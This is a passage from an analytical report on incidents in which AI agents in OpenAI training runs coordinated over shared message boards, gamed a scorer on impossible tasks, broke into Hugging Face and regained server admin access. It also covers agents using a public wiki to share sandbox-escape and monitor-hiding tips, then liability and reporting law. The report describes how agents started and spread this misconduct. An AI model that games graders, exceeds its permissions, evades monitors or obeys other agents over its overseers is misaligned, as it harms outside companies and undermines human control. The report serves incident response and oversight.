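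The order of events was uncertain too. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, longer than the gap between the two July boards. Agents had also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial.

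Nobody could rerun the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to the research model that ran most of the agents, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of whether the attack depended on a particular agent. The investigators also had no mandate to study how training had produced the behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and run experiments that leave out parts of the data.

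Hugging Face had much less evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published four days before OpenAI made the connection, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The messages that could show which agent had recruited which were on OpenAI's server, so Hugging Face had little chance of distinguishing the agents that started the misbehavior from those they corrupted.

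### Which agent was the source?

The founder of the main board is the obvious candidate for the source of the misbehavior, though it was not the first agent to misbehave. Agents in training had used a board since May, and other agents had started a smaller one about five hours before the main one. The founder didn't know about the smaller board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed other agents' activity on the server, and thought of asking them for help. It therefore fits the definition of a source, as does any other agent that had the same idea independently.

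The founder didn't fully understand its own role. When other agents began posting, it reasoned that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time, although most had found its board and copied it. An investigator who relied on the founder's account would have counted too many agents as sources of the messaging.

The attack probably did not depend on the founder either. If the founder had given up on its task, the smaller board would still have existed. The founder seems to have prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, but other agents might well have thought of that too. In May, agents in unrelated training runs had found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them without contact with this board.

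The attack more plausibly depended on the agent that found the credentials. The same agent found the first way to get data out of a Hugging Face server, which drew in hundreds of others. But it was searching because of a request on the board, so in this respect it was one of the corrupted agents. OpenAI also counted 14 working credentials in one public dataset, so another agent might have found them a little later.

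The founder's successor had the most influence over the board's early projects. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that began with the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

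But the successor mostly organized attempts to fool the scorer. It sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face, then seemed to drop the attack when they turned up nothing useful for its task. Other agents coordinated the attack, including the one that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Which agent was most influential therefore depends on whether the overseer is asking about the cheating or the attack.

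The impossible tasks explain much more than any of these agents does about why so many others were trying to cheat in the first place. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but they still left agents stuck for a long time. OpenAI also found that agents with larger budgets for reasoning were more likely to join the board.

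Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented more of the misconduct than removing any single agent. This supports the view that overseers should concentrate on the conditions agents work under. Vaid's results also support it, since one sentence in the instructions produced much of the cheating.

### Why the other agents joined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack. About 20% were already involved when an agent confirmed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, and most of the others followed within hours. Some may have taken part only briefly.

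Many of these agents had been trying to cheat before they found the board, as Anderson suspected. The same agent could therefore have started cheating on the test on its own and been drawn by others into attacking Hugging Face. An overseer who sorts agents into those that start misbehavior and those that are corrupted has to do it separately for each kind of misbehavior.

The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one reason.

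| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To get credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

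Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check this sorting closely, and stated reasons can leave out the real ones. Taken at face value, the sorting suggests that only a quarter of the agents joined partly because another agent had given them the work, while nearly all the agents hoped to learn something that would help with their own tasks. Training agents to refuse orders from other agents would therefore not be enough, because they would also have to reject forbidden plans that seemed useful to them.

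Some agents did come under pressure. The successor assigned certain agents to recruit volunteers for experiments on the scorer. These experiments could ruin a volunteer's own task, and the recruiters usually approached agents that had little budget left. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it to "please honor commit" because the results would save hundreds. The volunteer hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then decided that fairness required it to go ahead.

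OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes similar pressure during the attack itself. One agent stopped before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents trusting goals from other agents when they should not.

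Refusals were rare. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators describe only one that declined to take part at all, because it judged the activity malicious. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not join, but they may have been busy with other projects rather than refusing.

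One objection did change another agent's behavior. An agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials. So an agent central to the attack could also restrain others, and an overseer who classed it only as a culprit would have missed that.

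No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Early warnings from honest teammates had sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's teams, so a simple way to report problems might have helped here.

### The board that came back after OpenAI erased it

Before the attack, OpenAI had erased one message board as a side effect of repairing the server. Agents had used the board from May until early July, when their traffic caused an outage. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh version of the server, which wiped every message. OpenAI also removed shared credentials and blocked a route that agents had used to gain control of the server. The next day, it restarted the tests with new agents. About 19 hours after the first of them began, agents were leaving each other notes again.

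The new agents can't have learned this from the old messages, because those messages no longer existed and the agents started with clean contexts. But like the earlier agents, they had impossible tasks and a shared server. OpenAI had also trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. In a later review, it found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the model. OpenAI believes the training reinforced this behavior and probably made the July agents more likely to think of a message board.

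If so, the distinction between sources and converts becomes less clear. A July agent that left the first note was a source, because no other agent had prompted it. But its tendency to leave notes may have come from training that rewarded earlier agents for doing so. Neither erasing messages nor giving each agent a clean context can remove that kind of influence.

However, the wipe was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI did not give the same tasks and server to a comparable model that had never trained alongside a message board. The impossible tasks alone might have led that model's agents to build a message board too.

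The messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. After July 13, a new group of agents found the main board and began using some of the methods posted there. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing every agent from the first week would not have prevented either event unless OpenAI had also cleaned the server.

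### Hundreds of copies of one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, so nearly all the sources and converts had identical weights. This weakens the strongest reason for treating sources differently, which is that their weights might be at fault. If these weights were faulty, the converts had the same fault. Any of the converts could have become a source after a reset.

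An agent that starts misbehavior can differ little from one it corrupts. The founder and its successor had the same task and probably ran on the same model. The known differences are that the founder started earlier and the successor had more budget left. If they had started in the opposite order, the successor might well have founded the board.

OpenAI did not try to separate the agents that started the misbehavior from the agents they corrupted. By July 23 it had shut down all but one low-traffic version of the model's family and locked away the weights, and it found and shut down the last version on July 29. It also stopped training the research model and the models derived from it. This was reasonable, because if the weights were at fault, replacing the agent that started the misbehavior with another copy of the same model would have achieved nothing.

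The weights can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on several models, and only about 1,200 used the board. Copies of the research model were less likely to take part if they had easier tasks or smaller budgets. Identical weights gave many agents the potential to start or join the misconduct, but their circumstances affected which ones did.

OpenAI did treat the two models in the attack differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, remained in public use with safeguards that were missing from the test. OpenAI says the agents running on it mostly followed others, for example by repeating a technique that another agent had already worked out or using a credential from the board. Distinguishing a model that leads from one that follows might therefore be useful even when distinguishing between individual copies isn't. But GPT-5.6 Sol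 ran so few of the agents that few of the leaders would probably have been running on it anyway.

### When the coordinators stopped

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know the cause, but they think an outside process probably ended these runs.

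The agents' activity then fell from 7,677 actions on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13, according to Hugging Face's daily count, reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Removing the coordinators may have helped break up the attack, but many ordinary participants stopped with them, which would have reduced activity even if the coordinators had been unimportant. The agents had also found little about the scorer, so the remaining ones had less reason to continue, and on July 13 Hugging Face shut them out.

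The attack also continued after its coordinators stopped. Nearly a day later, early on July 13, agents copied private source code from Hugging Face. On the same day, a different agent became an important coordinator, and agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own server. If coordinators are this easy to replace, removing them only delays the misconduct.

A fair test would stop only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of ordinary agents in others, then compare how much the remaining agents did. No one has run this test with a group of this size.

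### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI names four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The first two help explain why some agents started misbehaving, and the last two help explain how the misconduct spread. OpenAI's plans address both the origin and the spread, but they apply to all agents and do not depend on identifying which one started the misconduct.

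In the first days, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, disabled 311 storage areas on the server that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It then removed the shared server from this part of its research systems. Its longer-term changes include stronger sandboxes, two separate layers of network controls, and tighter limits on any service that several agents can reach. These should make it harder for an agent to escape its sandbox or reach other agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

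OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. It plans to discourage agents from exploiting flaws in grading, which could mean that fewer agents start misbehavior. It also plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels where nobody has verified the sender, which could mean that other agents corrupt fewer of them. OpenAI has not reported how well either measure works.

Better instructions may help sooner. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, models working on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention messages from other agents, so the result may show that fewer agents would start such an attack, but not that fewer would join one already under way.

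The other main change is that AI monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions in more of OpenAI's training and testing, with the goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Many agents were already on the board by then, so staff would probably have had to stop the whole test, not just the agent that started the board. OpenAI is building tools to halt all work of a given type or all agents of a given kind.

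An alert helps only if someone acts on it. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the earlier message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a group of ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The people who handled the outage in early July did not realize how significant the board was. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behavior staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and on who can decide to stop a test.

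## Incident rules and who answers for each agent

OpenAI's new rules on when staff must escalate a problem are part of incident response, the routine an organization follows when its systems fail or come under attack. Security teams had such routines long before they had AI agents. The law adds duties to report some incidents and to pay for some of the harm. Nobody wrote these rules to distinguish the agent that starts misbehavior from the agents it corrupts, but some already treat the origin of an incident separately from its spread.

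### Containment, removal and recovery

Suppose a virus enters an office computer through an email and copies itself to three others. Responders first contain it, perhaps by disconnecting all four machines. They then delete the virus and close the gap that let the email through. Finally, they restore the machines, usually from backups. They clean the first computer the same way as the other three, and it matters mainly because it shows where the gap was.

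The main US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which the standards institute NIST published to replace a 2012 version. It defines an incident as an occurrence, which can involve any number of machines. Its recommendations follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, under which responders establish the root cause and, as a separate task, estimate the incident's magnitude. Responders therefore investigate origin and spread separately, but the guidance doesn't set different treatment for the machine where the incident began and the machines it spread to. Nelson and colleagues leave out detailed procedures because these change too often and vary too much between organizations.

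In one of their examples, an attacker corrupts a vendor's software, which then reaches the vendor's customers. The vendor resembles a source and the customers resemble converts. They are handled differently, but only because each company cleans up its own systems. Agents that belong to one company have no such natural division.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, adapts the routine to systems built on language models. It sorts incidents by where the attack came in, with separate advice for attacks on the AI system itself, on its supply chain and on an outside company that provides the model.

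Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, draws a more specific rule from OWASP's list of threats to agents. When one agent's error spreads to others, it recommends isolating the agent where the error began and tracing how it spread from there. That is sound advice while the first agent is still spreading the error. If other agents have taken over, as happened after the coordinators of the Hugging Face attack stopped, responders have to isolate them too.

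### When the infection is text

Security software can search for a computer virus's exact code, but a bad instruction in an agent's context is ordinary language, which the next agent may reword. OWASP therefore advises security teams to examine the wording of prompts as well as system logs and network traffic.

Kovrr, a company that sells risk-management software, argues that if nobody broke in, there is nothing to remove, and a team trained to hunt intruders will waste its first hours looking for one. It would give the case to whoever owns the agent and its permissions. This suits an agent that deviated spontaneously. But even without a break-in, there is usually something to remove, such as a saved note, a teammate's message or a misleading sentence in the instructions.

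The right repair depends on where the fault is. As Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out, faults in different places can produce the same harmful actions but require different evidence and repairs. The main cases are:

| Where the fault is | How responders can look for it | What the repair must include |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Test a fresh copy with suspected triggers | A different model |
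| Memory or a startup file | Read the saved text and find out who wrote it | Removal of the entry, including from backups |
| An add-on or tool | Inspect its code and instructions | Removal from every agent that uses it |
| A message or web page the agent did not save | Read the full transcript | A cleared context and a block on the original text |

Responders can skip the first row for an agent they know another agent corrupted, unless it runs on the same model as a source with that fault.

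Responders should copy an agent's context before they clear it, because the context shows which agent misled which and an ordinary restart destroys it. Containment also has to cover messages and files the agent has already sent. Matsuoka warns that an agent that can only draft text may look harmless while it passes a bad instruction to an agent with more authority.

Before restoring an agent from a backup, responders also need to know when it took in the bad instruction. If an agent saved the instruction on Monday and first acted on it on Thursday, restoring Wednesday's backup will bring the instruction back. The date differs from agent to agent, so knowing which agent was first isn't enough.

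### Two firms and an injured customer

Agents are not legal persons, so a court can't order one to pay damages, and responsibility falls on people and companies. In one of OWASP's examples, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

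Suppose firm A sells bicycle parts and firm B repairs bicycles. B's agent has instructions to check a safety certificate before it orders a brake. A's agent falsely tells it that workshops skip this check for one brake model. B's agent orders the brake without checking, B's mechanic fits it, and the brake fails and injures a customer. A's agent is the source and B's agent is the convert.

The customer's simplest claim is against B. The customer paid B and had no way of knowing that A's agent existed. B also chose to let an agent order safety parts, and it could have made the certificate check a fixed step that no agent can skip. If B could avoid liability by blaming A, firms would have less reason to make their agents cautious about strangers. The Air Canada decision supports the same conclusion, although it involved only one company's chatbot.

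The argument for holding A liable is that its agent made the false statement and only A can repair that agent. If A sells to a hundred workshops, one repair at A probably costs less than a hundred new checks. But if B buys from a hundred suppliers, one check at B protects against all of them. A could also argue that it reasonably expected a workshop to inspect the certificate, so B's failure to do so was an independent cause of the injury.

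A court could also hold each firm liable for the whole loss. The customer could then collect the full damages, say €100,000, from either firm, and the firm that paid could recover a share from the other. If the court put 60% of the responsibility on A, B could pay the customer and then claim €60,000 from A. If A were bankrupt, B would bear that €60,000 loss instead of the customer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach to defective products, including software, that come onto the market after December 9, 2026.

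Joint liability seems the best starting point for an injury like this, because the customer doesn't have to find out which agent misled which. Which agent started the misbehavior then affects only how firms A and B split the damages. But a small, careful firm may end up paying for much of another firm's mistake, which could discourage it from letting its agents deal with other firms at all.

A and B might both have claims against the model's developer. Those claims would be strongest if the fault was in the weights, and weaker if A had instructed its agent to close sales by any means. The owner of the platform where the two agents interacted has the weakest connection to the injury, unless it knew about such messages and could have stopped them, or had promised to verify what sellers said.

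To recover damages from A, B would probably have to show that A's message made the difference. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, if a gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, the chance that seeing it made the difference was only about 54%, which barely meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". For gpt-4.1, it was about 90%. Some US courts have accepted similar arithmetic in cases about harmful drugs, where exposure that more than doubles a risk can count as the probable cause of an illness.

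Firms may also fail to notice an outbreak that spreads between them. Matsuoka gives an example with two classes of agents, neither of which could sustain the spread by itself. The same reasoning applies to two firms. Suppose each affected agent corrupts an average of 0.5 agents in its own firm and 0.6 in the other. The spread would die out within either firm alone, where the reproduction number is 0.5, but it grows because the number across both firms is 1.1. If each firm counted only the infections passed between its own agents, both might think they had the problem under control.

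In Matsuoka's example, isolating the agents and limiting what could persist between sessions lowered the combined figure from 1.092 to 0.381. If only the source's operator had to pay for such an outbreak, the other firm would have too little reason to adopt the same controls.

### DseWiki and the search for an operator

Before anyone can make a claim against an operator, they have to know who the operator is. In May and June 2026, agents took over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research tasks and had permission to read the web but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers, ways to escape restrictions and tips for hiding from human monitors.

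Four researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they counted roughly 17,000 posts there and about 18,000 in total, with the rest on other sites. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates:

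| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents begin posting collections of links on DseWiki. |
| June 2 | A human moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them. |
| June 16 | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. |
| June 19 | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages. |
| June 22 | The activity stops. |
| July 1–2 | A last burst of edits appears, on a different topic. |

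In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter describe how the researchers connected the posts to OpenAI. The posts came at superhuman speed and focused on the kind of question AI companies use in tests. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

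None of these clues is strong by itself, since anyone can choose a name and many companies rent computers from Azure. Visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco were better evidence, because they began on June 21 and the edits stopped the next day. OpenAI confirmed its role on September 5, the day after the researchers published their report.

Outsiders identified the company but not the agent that began the activity. The posts carried more than 3,700 names, and one agent may have used several names or several agents may have shared one. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) explains that the researchers had only the posts, not the agents' reasoning. So they could see who posted first but not whether a later agent found the wiki independently or followed another agent there.

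Willison suggests that the model may have learned in training which wiki to use, in which case later agents would have known where to look without a message from an earlier one. OpenAI similarly thinks training made the July agents more likely to set up a message board.

Volunteers soon searched for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a volunteer who gave the published data to his own agent and had it look for the same odd names and phrases. His group found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. The volunteers mostly couldn't tell whose agents had written the posts.

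### What OpenAI knew and disclosed

Sources told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people also said that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The visits on June 21 suggest that someone at OpenAI knew much earlier, but they don't show when senior officials found out. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its first statement when it had learned of the episode.

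OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a research matter and usually described such behavior in research publications. The attack on Hugging Face was a security breach, so it went through the normal incident process. The company acknowledged that misbehaving models had begun to cause new kinds of harm outside the laboratory, and said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting such harm.

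The distinction has some basis, since the Hugging Face attack broke into another company's systems and did more obvious damage. But it leaves out the wiki's owner and moderator, who had to deal with the posts whatever OpenAI called them. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately. If it had, the moderator would have known in June, instead of September, whom to contact.

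After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The outside investigation of the attack couldn't answer the question either, because its scope, Redwood Research notes, excluded the earlier incidents in training. It also excluded OpenAI's planned remedies. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside investigators depend on OpenAI for access and have reason to stay on good terms with it.

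On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. Critics want the law to decide which incidents must be published, because a company that chooses for itself could leave out the one outsiders most need to know about.

### What the reporting laws require

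Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The article sets no number of days, but a code of practice that OpenAI has signed does. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

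Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care. An incident is reportable if a malfunction leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Suppose A's agent misled B's agent, which then caused an injury. If both agents counted as high-risk systems, both providers might have to report the injury, because A's agent could have contributed to it indirectly.

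California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

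As enacted, these three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Deadline | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs involved |
| Article 73 | Normally 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases | The incident, after the provider finds a likely causal link to its system |
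| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved |

None of these requires a company to label agents as sources or converts. The EU code comes closest, because a proper account of the chain of events should show where the misconduct began and how it reached other agents, although a company could describe the chain without listing every agent affected. Under SB 53, a short statement that "agents attacked an outside company" might be enough.

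OpenAI's internal procedure covers more than California requires. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's response teams assess an incident's root cause, scope and impact. Regulators could likewise ask for separate findings on how the misconduct began and on which agents and outside systems it reached. That would be more useful than making a company name one guilty agent, especially when hundreds of copies ran on the same model.

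The harder problem is that an incident may never trigger the present rules. The Next Web judges that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories. The European Commission did confirm on September 7 that it had received a report about DseWiki, but it did not say when the report arrived. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

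Even a report to the AI Office doesn't inform the public or the owner of a website agents have used. Members of the European Parliament have called on the office to act itself instead of relying on companies to report (Benton, 2026). The office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. The requests followed the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

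American law leaves a wider gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the brake example, the injured customer could then have a claim against the model's developer as well as A and B. If both agents ran on the same developer's model, the customer would also have less need to find out which one started the misbehavior.

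Someone inside a company has to be responsible for making the report. The EU code requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Without these assignments, if an outbreak spans several teams' agents, each team could wait for the team that owns the source to act.

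### Agent identifiers and activity logs

DseWiki's moderator could have contacted OpenAI in early June if each post had carried an identifier leading to the responsible company. In a typical scheme, an operator registers its agents, and their messages carry an identifier that others can look up. A digital signature that only the operator can produce makes the identifier hard to fake.

Without signatures, even a site built for agents can't verify who is posting. Moltbook had more than 1.6 million registered agents in February 2026, but researchers from the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or roughly 94 agents each. One of the researchers obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site (Fortune, 2026).

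Tracing misconduct from one agent to another requires a record of every handoff as well as a name. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software and machines, warns that root causes are hard to find in multi-agent systems unless operators log and sign each step separately. With such records, B could prove what A's agent told it. If A's agent had only repeated a third firm's claim, A could prove that too and pass part of the bill to that firm.

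Identifiers work best for agents that aren't trying to hide. The DseWiki agents shared ways to mask their behavior, so they might have left an identifier off. An operator could have its network add the identifier to all outgoing traffic, but an agent that got around the network's controls would also avoid the identifier. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers only if they could tell them from people.

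Permanent identifiers also raise privacy objections, because websites could use a personal agent's identifier to track its owner across the internet. The agent could instead use a different code on each site, with a registry that reveals the owner only after an incident. But someone would have to run that registry and decide who may learn an owner's identity. Detailed logs are riskier, because they contain whatever the agents read, including medical details and private messages. A store of logs can also become a target. The Wiz researcher who examined Moltbook's database found users' email addresses and private conversations between agents.

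An operator could reduce that risk by deleting the full text of messages after a few months and keeping only a signed record of each one's sender, recipient and time. Investigators could then trace the paths the misbehavior might have taken between agents, but they couldn't tell which messages had spread it.

Keeping logs is probably cheaper than analyzing them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $300 of computing per transcript, so the same analysis of 10,000 transcripts would cost about $3 million. Few companies would pay that for routine checks, though they might after a serious incident. Lawmakers could limit the burden by requiring full logs only for agents that can spend money, publish or change other people's systems. But an agent that can only send messages to other agents can still start misbehavior, and under that rule its logs would be the least complete.
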